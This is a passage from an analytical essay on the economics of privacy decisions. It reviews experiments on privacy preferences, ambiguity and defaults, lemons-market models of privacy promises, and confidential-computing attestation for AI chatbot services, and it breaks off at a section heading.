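Svirsky used a placebo test to check whether people had failed to click because they didn't want to make the effort or didn't understand the screen. The hidden column contained a second sum of money instead of a privacy setting, and the sums matched what people in a separate experiment had been willing to pay for privacy. This time 66% clicked to reveal it. The button and layout were the same, so some people must have been avoiding information about privacy in particular.

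Svirsky based the design on experiments about generosity. Offered either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each, most people choose the equal split. If the stranger's payment is hidden but free to look up, many take the $6 without looking. With both privacy and generosity, people seem to behave better by their own standards when they can't avoid knowing the consequences of their choice.

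The experiment overlapped with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an outside app. *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2018), an earlier draft, compares new groups of participants before, during and after the peak of the news. The share who refused the plain offer hardly changed. When the settings were hidden, the share who kept their profile private rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 46% some forty days later. The news apparently got more people to look at the settings without making them value their profiles more, so L in the calculus stayed about the same.

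US privacy law relies heavily on telling people about data practices and letting them choose. Companies' critics often ask for shorter and clearer notices, but most of Svirsky's participants skipped a two-word notice that read either "high privacy" or "low privacy".

### Which card a shopper starts with

People can also put very different values on the same data even when they can see the terms clearly. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) showed this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* with gift cards at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Their assistants surveyed 349 women entering two clothing stores. The reward was either a $10 card whose purchases nobody would link to the shopper's name, or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to it.

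Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other. Others started with neither and simply chose.

| How the choice began | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| She held the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
| She held neither, and read about the anonymous card first | 42.2% |
| She held neither, and read about the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| She held the $12 card | 9.7% |

Every shopper in the table chose between the same two options, $10 with privacy or $12 without. If a shopper had a settled view of whether keeping her purchase records private was worth $2, the card she already held should not have affected her choice. In another group, the anonymous card was also worth more, and 95.7% chose it, so the shoppers understood the offer.

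Economists call the least a person would take to give something up her willingness to accept, and the most she would give to get it her willingness to pay. The first is usually larger. In a working-paper version, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, in *What is privacy worth?*, estimate how much larger it was here. They assume that each shopper valued her privacy at either $2 or nothing. The average value is then 0.52 × $2 = $1.04 among those who started with privacy and about 19 cents among those who would have had to buy it, and

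1.04 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.47.

The average reported ratio for ordinary goods is 2.92. The comparison with 5.47 is rough because no shopper named a price. The 5.47 is the ratio of two percentages, 52.1 and 9.7, with a little rounding. The two groups were also made up of different shoppers, so no individual contradicted herself.

Holding a card seems to have changed how much some shoppers wanted it, because inertia alone does not fit all the results. Suppose 42% of shoppers keep whichever card they are given, and 17% of the rest want the anonymous one. Then about 52% of those who start with the anonymous card would keep it, and about 10% of those who start with the other card would switch to it, which closely match the observed figures. But only 17% of the shoppers who started with neither card should then have picked the anonymous one, and between 27% and 42% did.

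Acquisti and colleagues also posed hypothetical versions of the choice to 240 people in hospital cafeterias. Of those who imagined holding the anonymous $10 card, 60% said they would keep it if the other card was worth $12, and 60% if it was worth $14. Follow-up questions showed that the extra $2 made no difference because most people's valuations lay near the extremes. Many valued the privacy of their purchases at less than 25 cents and many others at more than $11, so the average valuation represents very few people in the group.

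Because of this gap, L can have two values in the decision rule. Say the driver would want $10 to let a provider train on her chats but would pay only $2 to stop it, and that allowing it gives her extra features worth $5. If training is off when she signs up, she leaves it off because the $5 benefit is less than the $10 she would want. If it is on, she leaves it on because the $5 benefit is more than the $2 she would pay to stop it. She follows the calculus in both cases, but the company decides the outcome by setting the default.

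The effort of changing a setting has a similar effect. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2026) reports a field experiment in which the effort of choosing mattered more for online data sharing than users' preferences did. It estimates that browser-level privacy controls, which spare people from deciding again at every site, would improve users' welfare 150% more than a ban on manipulative consent screens would.

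### A week on a discussion site

Gift card and slider tasks are fairly different from typing. An online field experiment in Germany counted the words people wrote on a real discussion website about the threat of terrorism. Participants could use the site for a week, then answered questions about their privacy concerns and what they had gained from using the site. The final analysis covered 559 participants.

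The study's preregistered analysis did not support the privacy calculus. Neither concern nor benefit predicted how much people wrote, and only their confidence in being able to use the site did. But that analysis suited the data badly, because 58% of participants had written nothing and several of the predictors overlapped. A revised analysis matched the calculus's predictions. People wrote an average of 77 words, and each extra point of concern on a seven-point scale went with 16 fewer words, while each extra point of benefit went with 27 more. Confidence still had the strongest association, at 73 words per point.

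The revised result supports the model, but not very strongly. It was exploratory, and participants answered the questions after the week was over, so those who had written a lot may have concluded that they couldn't have been very worried. Only 32% said they had actively weighed the advantages and disadvantages of commenting.

The experiment randomly varied only the site's buttons. According to the revised analysis, people with both "like" and "dislike" buttons wrote 48 fewer words on average (45% less) than people with neither, with no detectable difference in their privacy concerns or perceived benefits. Fear of getting public dislikes is probably a drawback of posting, and a defender of the privacy calculus could count it as one, but privacy questionnaires don't measure it.

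### From gift cards to chatbots

Lee and Weber's finding that most participants chose consistently is compatible with the inconsistent choices of the Pittsburgh shoppers. Lee and Weber never varied the starting point, so participants who ranked every combination without contradiction might have ranked them differently from another starting point. Many people can evidently make consistent privacy trades when someone shows them the terms. But they may not look for terms they aren't shown, and they may value their data differently when the default changes.

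None of these experiments involved an AI service. The effect of the starting point is the most likely to carry over, since it appears with so many other goods. A provider that trains on chats unless users opt out starts them with the less private option, like the shoppers who were first given the $12 card, so a low opt-out rate would be weak evidence that they don't mind. The exact figures shouldn't carry over, because a ratio of 5.47 for American women's shopping records in a mall is very little help in estimating what an AI user would want in exchange for her mother's diagnosis.

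The participants also knew who would see which facts if they sold a report or logged in with Facebook, and they had little reason to doubt the researchers' word. A chatbot user accepts some unknown chance of harm. These experiments leave that out, though Cofone's experiment examined this kind of uncertainty.

Svirsky's result is the hardest to transfer, because the hidden label was true. A user who clicks through to a chatbot's privacy policy gets a promise. Suppose the label in Svirsky's experiment had been right only with probability a. A person who clicked and followed it could then expect 0.27 + av, and the click would be worth

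(a − 0.5)v − 0.25.

For someone who values her anonymity at $1, a label that is always right is worth 25 cents, and one that is right three-quarters of the time is worth nothing. So someone who skips a privacy policy may be avoiding bad news, or she may have judged correctly that reading it wouldn't help her decide. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by varying the label's reliability, telling participants how reliable it is, and counting how many still decline to view it when it is always right.

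## Experiments comparing known and unknown privacy risks

Researchers can test whether people treat an unknown chance of a privacy harm like a known one by telling some participants the chance, giving others only a range, and keeping everything else the same.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared known and unknown privacy risks with 610 people they recruited online, using a task that fairly closely resembles an AI user's decision.

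### An AI that might leak

Participants first gave personal details such as their age, gender and income range, and answered questions that measured their attitudes to risk, to waiting for money and to sharing it. They then entered a simulated online shop and chose between two baskets of products. The standard basket was worth 20 coins and the basket personalized by an AI was worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. To get the AI's basket, they had to submit three facts about themselves.

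Next, every participant could buy a product worth 150 coins from a seller that used an algorithm to set prices. The algorithm normally charged 100 coins, but it charged 130 if the participant's data had leaked to it.

Half of the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. The rest knew only that it was somewhere between 10% and 50%. Each half contained three groups of about a hundred people:

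- In the preference group, the data that could leak were the participant's measured attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing.
- In the sensitive group, they were gender, age and income range.
- In the neutral group, participants submitted gender, age and income range too, but nothing could leak. A lottery with the same chances decided whether they paid a 30-coin surcharge.

The neutral group faced the same amounts of money and the same chances as the other groups. If people in those groups chose the AI less often, the money could not be the reason.

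If p is the chance of the 30-coin loss, the AI's basket is worth

35 − 30p

on average. That comes to 32 coins at 10%, 26 at 30% and 20 at 50%. The standard basket is always worth 20. The break-even probability is therefore 15 ÷ 30 = 50%, which is also the top of the range. A person who cares only about expected money never does worse by choosing the AI, whatever she guesses, and even at 50% she comes out level. (The results section of the paper gives the average gain at 30% as 5 coins, but its payoffs make it 6.)

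The shares who chose the AI were as follows:

| Chance of the loss | Neutral | Preference data | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 30% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Unknown, 10% to 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

When participants knew the chance of a leak, the threat of one made no visible difference to how often they chose the AI. When they didn't, both privacy groups chose the AI less often than the neutral group. The difference was clear for sensitive data (p = 0.002) and borderline for preference data (p = 0.048). The gap between the two privacy groups could easily be due to chance.

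### Does the effect depend on not knowing?

Erlei and colleagues conclude that ambiguity about leaks drives people away from the AI more than a dislike of leaks as such. This would mean that a privacy threat has a larger effect when the chance of a leak is unknown than when it is known. They compare the three groups within each half of the experiment and find an effect in only one half, but they don't directly test the difference between the halves, and they leave planned tests of the interaction to future work.

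An effect that is significant in one half and not in the other may still be about the same size in both. With a hundred people per group, chance variation could hide a fall of ten percentage points among the people who knew the risk.

The published shares allow a rough check, assuming that "about 50%" adoption in the three known-risk groups means exactly 50%. The threat of a leak then did not change adoption under known risk but lowered it by 18 points under ambiguity (from 56% to an average of 38%). The 18-point difference between these effects has a standard error of about 8.6 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 35 points. The interaction is therefore probably real but only just significant. If adoption in the neutral group had been three points higher than in the privacy groups under known risk, the interval would include zero.

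A third of the 18 points also comes from the neutral group, where adoption was about 6 points higher when people didn't know the chance. Erlei and colleagues treat that rise as no difference. If it is noise, as it may well be, then some of the gap between the neutral and privacy groups is noise too.

### A small privacy cost at the tipping point

Erlei and colleagues suggest that the pattern arose because people in the privacy groups disliked the idea of a leak for reasons other than money, and people who didn't know the chance also assumed it was near the top of the range. A general dislike of ambiguity can't explain the pattern, since the neutral group faced the same range and chose the AI no less often.

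Write c for the number of coins a person would give up to avoid the non-financial side of the risk. She should choose the AI if

c < 15 − 30p.

Suppose c is 4 coins, or 8 cents. At a known 30% chance, the right-hand side is 6, so she chooses the AI. If she doesn't know the chance and guesses 45%, the right-hand side is only 1.5, so she refuses. A neutral participant who also guesses 45% has no privacy cost and still does better with the AI. Someone who follows the maxmin rule and plans for the worst credible chance, 50%, would also refuse if she had any privacy cost, because the two baskets tie at that chance.

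There is some evidence that losing privacy is a harm in itself. On a five-point scale, people in the privacy groups reported feeling about one point more betrayed by a leak than the neutral groups did by the surcharge. They felt this about equally whether or not they knew the chance of a leak, so betrayal alone can't explain why only one half of the experiment showed an effect. The idea that people guess pessimistically when given only a range is more speculative. Participants who faced the range later used a slider to report what they believed the chance was, and comparing their answers across groups would be a good test of this idea.

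If this explanation is right, the result depends heavily on the top of the range, which Erlei and colleagues set exactly at the break-even point. With a range of 20% to 40%, which has the same midpoint, the AI would still be 3 coins ahead in the worst case, so a privacy cost of less than 3 coins would no longer matter. The bus driver's late-night question is even further from the break-even point if the answer is worth much more to her than the worst credible loss.

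The explanation also has trouble with the known-risk groups. If everyone cared only about expected money and a few coins' worth of privacy, nearly all the neutral participants should have chosen the AI, and about half refused. Erlei and colleagues put this down to aversion to risk. Another possible reason is that many people would have turned down the higher price. Participants had to state in advance the highest price they would accept, and among neutral participants who used the AI the average was only about 105 to 110 coins. Someone with a limit of 110 buys at 100 and gains 50 coins, but walks away at 130 and gains nothing. A leak costs her 50 coins, not 30, and the AI's basket is then worth

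35 − 0.3 × 50 = 20

at the known chance, exactly the same as the standard basket. For her, the smallest privacy cost should have been enough to put her off the AI even though she knew the risk. The privacy groups showed no sign of this, which is a little odd, though with so few people in each group it could have been there and gone unnoticed.

### Bidding for a guarantee

Participants then bid for a privacy label that would guarantee no leak in a second round with a new shop and a new AI. Neutral participants instead bid to avoid the surcharge lottery. Each person bid between 0 and 30 coins against a random price from the same range. As with the random offers in Lee and Weber's experiment, participants did best by bidding what the label was worth to them.

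The label was worth at most 15 coins, because a participant could always get 20 coins from the standard basket without it and could get 35 from the AI's basket with it. People who had refused the AI because of the risk should therefore have bid 15, and people who had accepted it should have bid less, since the risk bothered them less. A user who cared only about money and faced a known 30% risk should have bid 0.3 × 30 = 9 coins.

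Users bid an average of 17.7 coins for the label, which was more than it could be worth. Non-users bid an average of 13.6, although they were predicted to bid more than users. Erlei and colleagues interpret these results as strong demand for certainty about privacy and suggest that companies could recover the cost of independent verification.

The bids don't support that very well. They hardly differed between the groups, so people offered about as much to avoid an ordinary surcharge as to avoid a leak. Ambiguity also made little difference, since users bid an average of 17.3 coins when they knew the chance and 18.3 when they didn't. Both averages are close to 15, which is the highest sensible bid but also the average someone would reach by bidding at random between 0 and 30. Overbidding also cost little. A user who valued the label at 9 coins lowered her expected earnings by just over one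 coin, or about 2 cents, if she bid 17.3.

People's bids after a leak are better evidence that privacy mattered to them. Everyone learned whether the loss had happened and could then change their bid. The leak and the surcharge cost the same amount of money, but people whose data had leaked raised their bids by 3.65 coins in the preference group and 2.86 in the sensitive group, while neutral participants who had drawn the surcharge lowered theirs by 0.23.

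The reluctance to use the AI did not last. In the second round, with label purchases taken into account, the privacy groups used it at least as much as the neutral group, even under ambiguity. People who had suffered a leak were much more likely than everyone else to use the AI in that round. Erlei and colleagues mention habituation and resignation as possible reasons, but a simpler one is that only people who had chosen the AI in the first round could have a leak. The regression compares them with a group that includes everyone who had refused it.

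### Preferring not to know

Unlike the participants in that experiment, those in Sachs and Schnurr's online experiment (*Privacy Risks in Digital Markets*, 2022) repeatedly chose between a known and an unknown chance that the researchers would disclose their personal data. Most people preferred the known chance when disclosure was unlikely. When disclosure was likely, the pattern reversed, and a significant share preferred the unknown chance.

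A poster describes the method and gives preliminary results from 172 students. The students took a 16-question logic test, and drawing chips from a bag determined whether the researchers would disclose their test results to others, much as in Ellsberg's urn experiments. For some students the chips came in ten colours, which made the chance of disclosure about 10%, and for others they came in two, which made it about 50%. The mix of colours was known for one bag and unknown for the other.

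Sachs and Schnurr measured each student's attitude to ambiguity by finding the known chance of disclosure that the student considered equivalent to the unknown bag. Suppose a student in the ten-colour group minds the unknown bag as much as a known 16% chance. She is averse to ambiguity because the missing information makes the risk feel worse to her. If a student in the two-colour group minds the unknown bag only as much as a known 42% chance, he prefers ambiguity.

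Among students who saw disclosure as a loss, the average student was averse to ambiguity at 10% and sought it at 50%, though the evidence for the second result was weaker (p < 0.05, against p < 0.001). Students who apparently wanted others to see their scores were neutral on average at 10% and averse at 50%. Experiments with money had already found the same patterns, so they may not be specific to privacy.

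In *Privacy Risks and Ambiguity Preferences in the Internet of Things* (2022), Sachs and Schnurr registered a plan to repeat the comparison with about 1,000 people in Germany. Participants would imagine buying a home security camera and choose between a brand that publishes how many of its cameras hackers have broken into and a brand that doesn't. One group would read that experts put the general rate of break-ins at 10%, and the other at 50%. Sachs and Schnurr predict that more people in the 50% group will choose the brand that doesn't publish its figure. Because the purchase is imaginary, the answers would be weaker evidence than the students' choices, but the decision is much closer to choosing a chatbot.

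People might prefer an unknown chance to a known 50% chance because they can hope the unknown one is lower. The participants who left the privacy settings hidden in Svirsky's experiment may have had a similar motive.

### An offer from an unnamed buyer

Later papers sometimes mistakenly cite research by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags as evidence for the opposite effect, that uncertainty makes people value their data less. Erlei and colleagues, for instance, describe it as showing that people value their information less when they don't know who will receive it or how the recipient will use it.

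Acquisti and Grossklags (2012), in *An Online Survey Experiment on Ambiguity and Privacy*, report that people valued a vague offer for their data differently when it came as a discount. The difference was mainly driven by the participants' gender. In their 2005 working paper on the same reframing, they asked 119 people how much money they would want for each of 13 kinds of data, from their name to their future health history. The buyer was a marketing company, and participants were told they could neither know nor control what it would do with the data. Many refused at any price. For past and current health history, 48 of 118 people answered "never", and for social security numbers 97 did.

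The same people then read that they could exchange the information for a discount on a $500 item they wanted. For nine of the 13 kinds of data (ten by a looser standard), significantly more people accepted than had been willing to sell for $500 or less. Those who named a figure both times often asked for less the second time.

Nobody in this survey knew what the buyer would do with the data, so the survey couldn't show how people respond when they find out. It shows that the price people put on their data under ambiguity is easy to change. Acquisti and Grossklags suggest that people can easily appreciate a discount on a purchase but find it very hard to predict the consequences of releasing their data.

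The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The first question stressed that the buyer's plans were unknown and that the buyer could link the data to the person's identity, but the second didn't repeat this. Some people may have accepted the discount because they were no longer thinking about the buyer or because they pictured an ordinary shop. Both offers were hypothetical, so no one shared their health history.

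The working paper also examines a real offer that gave people incomplete information. At Pier 39 in San Francisco, visitors could enter a draw for a car by giving their age, job, combined household income and basic credit card information. The top prize was worth at most $25,000 and the chance of winning it was about 1 in 700,000, so an entry was worth less than 4 cents. The small print made the data the property of a second company, let a third use it for sales promotions and did not rule out further trade. As in many AI chats, the benefit was easy to work out, but the loss of privacy was nearly impossible to estimate.

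### What could reconcile the results

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments gave participants different choices. The students had to accept either a known or an unknown chance of disclosure, while Erlei and colleagues' participants could refuse but couldn't choose between the two. A person might prefer an unknown risk to a known 50% risk and still turn down the AI.

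The size of the risk also matters. Suppose people who don't know a probability start from the natural estimate and move 30% of the way towards a middling 40%. An unknown 10% risk then feels like 19%, and an unknown 50% risk feels like 47%. This fits the students' choices, since not knowing makes a small risk feel bigger and a large one slightly smaller. The midpoint of Erlei and colleagues' range, 30%, would feel like 33%. The extra three points are worth only 0.9 coins, which is too little to explain a fall from about 50% to 34% unless many people were almost exactly undecided.

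A more promising difference is who is responsible for the missing information. Nobody is to blame when a student doesn't know the colours of the chips in a bag, but customers can reasonably blame a shop that can't or won't say how often its AI leaks data, because it may be careless or hiding something. This would explain why ambiguity put people off in the privacy groups but not in the neutral group, where the loss came from a lottery, and it would fit the stronger feelings of betrayal. Similarly, *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports that people dislike a buyer profiting from reselling their data, and that neither the larger number of recipients nor the difference in risk accounts for this. People seem to care about how a company behaves as well as the chance of harm.

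If this explanation is right, chatbot users should be wary, because they are uninformed due to the provider's silence and not a bag of chips. But Erlei and colleagues' participants could also see the range and had to answer questions about the rules correctly before starting. Someone typing into a chatbot sees no range and, like the students who used the simulated ChatGPT, may not be thinking about privacy at all.

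If Sachs and Schnurr's results apply to real services, a provider with a low leak rate gains customers by publishing it, because most people prefer a known risk when it is small. A provider with a high rate has reason not to publish it, since some of its customers would rather not know. Voluntary disclosure would then be least likely where users need it most, and Sachs and Schnurr suggest that stronger legal obligations may be necessary in such cases. Sensible users could treat a provider's silence as a bad sign, but users who seek out ambiguity favor providers that stay silent.

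### Temptation or uncertainty

Cofone attributes the privacy paradox to uncertainty about the risk. The usual alternative explanation is temptation, where people take an immediate reward they would have turned down when it was still far off. Cofone argues that uncertainty can lead a perfectly rational person to behave the same way.

The argument borrows from research on delayed payments. Suppose a friend offers the driver $100 today or $130 in a year. She thinks he is equally likely to be reliable or to have a 50% chance of going broke each year. The chance that he can pay in a year is

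0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

so the $130 is worth $97.50 to her and she takes the $100. Now suppose he offers $100 in one year or $130 in two. The chance that he can still pay after two years is 0.625, so the options are worth $75 and $81.25, and she prefers to wait for the $130. She looks impatient only when the money is within reach, which is usually a sign of temptation.

But you can tell she isn't tempted from what she does a year later. If her friend is still solvent, she has more reason to think him reliable. The chance that he can pay after one more year is now about 83%, so the $130 is worth about $108 and she sticks to her plan. A person who gives in to temptation would drop the plan and take the $100.

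Cofone's experiment is based on the idea that people who know they are prone to temptation should be willing to pay to commit themselves in advance, while people waiting for information should be willing to pay to keep their options open.

Cofone recruited 357 people across the United States for a short survey about coffee. Their reward was a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let the researchers put their name and favourite drink on a promotional website. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. All vouchers arrived at the same time, regardless of when people chose.

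In the control group, waiting was free. In another group, waiting lowered both vouchers by a dollar, to $4 and $6. In the last group, choosing immediately lowered both vouchers by a dollar.

| Group | Chose privacy immediately | Chose disclosure immediately | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting free | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing immediately cost $1 | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

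Cofone counts the 14.4% who gave up $1 to wait as paying for flexibility, and the 10% who gave up $1 to choose privacy immediately as paying for commitment. More people paid for flexibility, which favours uncertainty over temptation as an explanation. But the comparison is between 17 people and 12, and a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.3. If both groups were equally willing to pay, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in ten.

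Cofone puts more weight on the size of the changes. When choosing immediately became costly, the share of participants who waited rose by 39 percentage points. When waiting became costly, it fell by only 7 points, which could be due to chance. Cofone concludes that people care more about keeping their options open than about committing themselves.

However, waiting also paid a dollar more. A person who expects no temptation and has no interest in the website should still wait, because she gets $7 instead of $6 on the same day for the effort of answering an email. Participants even read on the screen that the vouchers would "increase" if they waited. So the 60.8% could include many people who simply wanted the extra dollar.

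The two shifts also started from very different baselines. Only 21.8% of the control group waited, so that share could not have fallen by 39 points. In proportional terms, a one-dollar penalty deterred a third of those who would have waited and half of those who would have chosen immediately, a much smaller difference than the one between 7 and 39 points.

The 29.2% in the last row are the hardest to explain under either theory. They gave up a dollar by immediately disclosing their name and drink, when they could have waited a week and disclosed the same information for more money. This neither committed them to privacy nor kept their options open. Presumably they wanted to be finished or hadn't read the screen carefully. Some of the 12 people who supposedly paid to commit to privacy may have had the same reasons, so there is very little evidence for or against commitment.

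The experiment also gave temptation little chance to appear, because Cofone deliberately delayed every voucher so that nobody could have a coffee on the spot. A chatbot, by contrast, answers in seconds. Moreover, people who don't expect to give in to temptation would pay nothing for commitment, even if they gave in every time. Cofone acknowledges this limit, and also that temptation to use an app, rather than to disclose data, could still lead people to give data away.

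Cofone varied the price of waiting and gave every group the same information about the website. Because the experiment didn't compare a known risk with an unknown one, even a clear preference for waiting would not show that uncertainty makes people disclose more. Erlei and colleagues did compare the two, and in their first round people shared less when the chance of a leak was unknown.

The theory is weaker here too. In the example of the friend, the reward might disappear, so uncertainty gives the driver a reason to take it early. With a privacy harm, an unknown chance isn't necessarily a smaller one. If the chance is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, it averages 1%, and the expected loss is the same as at a known 1%. Uncertainty does lower the risk slightly over a long time. If those were yearly chances, the chance of at least one harm over 50 years would be about 32%, against 39% at a known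 1% a year. That difference is hardly enough to explain why someone would give data away for almost nothing. Cofone adds that people tend to give vague and distant harms less weight. This is plausible, but if vagueness explains the choice, it's less obvious that the choice is rational.

Cofone has better support for saying that a person can value privacy and still disclose when she can't tell what the risk is, since this already follows from the condition B > p_max × L. Cofone also concludes from the experiment that the law should give people clearer information and the right to withdraw their data later, and should rely less on nudges that protect them from their own impulses. The control group's choices give little support to the case for clearer information. Its members would have lost nothing by waiting and would have learned more about where their names would appear, yet 53% agreed to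 disclosure without that information. Those people would probably benefit more from a right to withdraw, which they could use after seeing the website.

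## Ways to make data practices checkable

Users learn little from a provider's promise to handle data carefully if a careless provider can make the same promise just as easily. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so the average car for sale gets worse and the price falls further.

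Suppose careful data handling costs a provider $3 a month per user, and each user would pay $5 a month for it. Both sides could gain, but users can't tell which providers are careful. If only half the providers that promise care deliver it, the promise is worth $2.50 to a user, which doesn't cover the cost. Some careful providers then give up, which lowers the value of the promise further. Eventually no provider handles data carefully, even though every user would have paid enough to cover the cost.

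*Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies* (Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar, 2003) applies this idea to websites. In its model, users can check a site at a cost T. B is the user's benefit from the transaction, and V is the cost of a privacy violation. P is the firm's benefit from the transaction, S is the cost of signalling that it respects privacy, and I is what it earns by selling the data.

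| | Firm respects privacy | Firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| User checks | User B − T, firm P − S | User −T, firm 0 |
| User doesn't check | User B, firm P − S | User B − V, firm P + I |

If nobody checks, every firm does better by selling the data. Users then start checking, firms start behaving, and users stop bothering. The cycle has a balance point, which follows from the table. When a share x of firms cheats, checking pays only if

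x(V − B) > T.

In Vila and colleagues' model, if a privacy violation costs a user $60, a transaction is worth $20 and checking a firm's practices costs $4, users check only when more than 10% of firms cheat. If checking costs $20, that threshold rises to 50%, and above $40 users never check. Vila and colleagues add that firms can change the cost of checking themselves, for instance by writing policies that are hard to understand, which keeps the market unstable.

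The model assumes that checking reveals the truth, but a user who reads a chatbot's policy spends T and learns only what the provider promises. The model also has an awkward result for users like the bus driver, whose late-night answer was worth far more than her expected loss. When B is larger than V, checking is never worthwhile for her, because she would use the service anyway. She can be right to disclose and still give the provider no reason to be careful.

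### What reputation can do

Akerlof's argument can't be the whole story, since people buy plenty of things whose quality they can't judge. Aleem, Cavusoglu and Benbasat (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Antecedents and Consequences of Privacy Uncertainty*, note that reputation systems and refunds have eased buyers' doubts about online sellers. A provider that hopes to be in business for decades also has a lot to lose from a scandal. It does better by keeping a promise if

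g < d × X

where g is what it would gain by breaking the promise, d is the chance that someone finds out, and X is what it would then lose. If cheating would earn $50 million and exposure would cost $2 billion in lost customers and fines, a detection chance above 2.5% is enough. The user can't detect anything, but engineers can resign and talk, and courts can demand documents.

Customers can punish a company for terms they dislike. After Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for its strongest models in June 2026, many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company backed away from the requirement in September. But these customers were reacting to a published rule, and the same pressure would reward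 a rival that published a better rule and ignored it.

Aleem and colleagues distinguish what a seller hides before a purchase from what it does afterwards, including how hard it works to protect the data. In their survey experiment on mobile apps, people were more uncertain about privacy when they thought the seller could act unseen after the sale. A notice that users read before agreeing doesn't address that uncertainty. Reputation works better for cars than for data practices because someone who buys a defective car usually finds out.

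### Disclosure and verification

Verifying a privacy promise requires evidence that would probably look different if the promise were false. A clearer privacy policy is disclosure rather than verification. So is a message that says "Your chat has been deleted", because a provider can show it whether or not it deletes anything.

Suppose the driver thinks 80% of providers are honest. Every honest provider publishes a reassuring policy, and so do 90% of the dishonest ones. Reading such a policy should raise her confidence that a provider is honest to only about 82%. If honest providers always passed a certain test and dishonest ones passed it 5% of the time, a pass should raise her confidence to nearly 99%.

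Disclosure can change p′, the risk she perceives, much more than it changes the risk her evidence supports. Culnan and Armstrong's result, for example, depended on what companies told their customers. A clear policy is still useful, because it lets experts compare providers and gives a regulator a definite promise to enforce.

### Proving what software a server runs

In practice, a language model needs readable text, because the known methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a chatbot. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that even proving cryptographically which model produced an answer slows the model by several orders of magnitude. A provider that controls both the hardware and the software can therefore usually read everything, as *OpenPcc* (2026) explains.

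Confidential computing limits this with special hardware. The server handles the text in an enclave, a sealed area that the machine's own operating system and administrators can't read. Remote attestation then proves to the user's device which software is running inside. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system for requests that are too demanding for a phone:

1. Apple calculates a fingerprint of each version of its server software and enters it in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
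2. A security chip in the server measures the software that is running and signs the resulting fingerprint with a key tied to that hardware.
3. The phone checks that the hardware has a valid certificate and that the fingerprint matches one in the log.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can open it.
5. The server answers the request and deletes it.

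If Apple secretly added a line of code that saved the driver's symptoms, the fingerprint would change and her phone would not send her request. Apple also routes requests through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker who controlled one server would have trouble steering her requests to it. If a server has separate AI chips, those need checking too. The protocol in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) requires proof from both the main processor and the graphics chip that runs the model.

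Attestation proves that the server runs a listed program, but not that the program is harmless, so someone has to inspect it. Apple promises to publish every production version within 90 days of logging it, but publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts. So for up to three months, a user may rely on software that no outsider has inspected. Apple couldn't quietly withdraw that software afterwards, so the log protects users partly by deterring Apple from running something harmful.

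The promise to leave no trace also depends on what the server does with requests. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits accepted that the promise could hold if the system only uses a model to answer requests, but not if it also trains models on them.

In the calculus, attestation lowers p in several ways. A server that keeps nothing has no chats for staff to read, thieves to steal or engineers to train on. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* adds that a subpoena can't extract queries the provider can't access. New terms also can't apply to old chats, so c, the chance that the terms change, no longer matters for those chats.

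The top of the credible range matters most. The driver's $20 letter to the bank was a hard case because the chance of a $400 loss could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%. If attestation let her rule out anything above 1%, the letter would be worth at least $16, and she should send it under every decision rule. Attestation wouldn't reduce L, though, and the copy on her phone would still be available to her sister or a cyclist's lawyer.

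### Who does the checking

Google's system for phones, Private AI Compute, also uses enclaves and attestation, but the user's phone relies on Google to check the attestation of Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security company NCC Group, describes how this works. The phone encrypts data to a key held by a Google service called Keystore. Keystore uses the key only for a server with a valid token, which another Google service, Borg Prime, issues after checking the server's attestation.

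Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives users a high level of protection from malicious insiders. It would not stop Google "as a whole organization", which could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied users' data elsewhere. This difference matters because companies themselves, rather than rogue administrators, made the changes to training and advertising in 2025 and 2026.

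Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes fingerprints of its server programs and plans to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Anderson and colleagues consider some of this power unavoidable, since whoever designs a chip can build in a hidden way to leak data. The same objection applies to Apple's servers that use Apple's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the system to Google's data centres, with chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. For components that could leak user data, the proof there relies on at least two independent vendors. If each of two vendors independently had a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both were corrupt would be 1 in 10,000. But a government that could pressure one vendor might be able to pressure both.

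*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, treats letting users audit the software as beneficial but optional. Without such audits, the system may still keep data confidential, but users have to trust the model's owner. A service can therefore use confidential computing without giving users anything to check. OpenAI began testing a confidential service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

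### Limiting what training can retain

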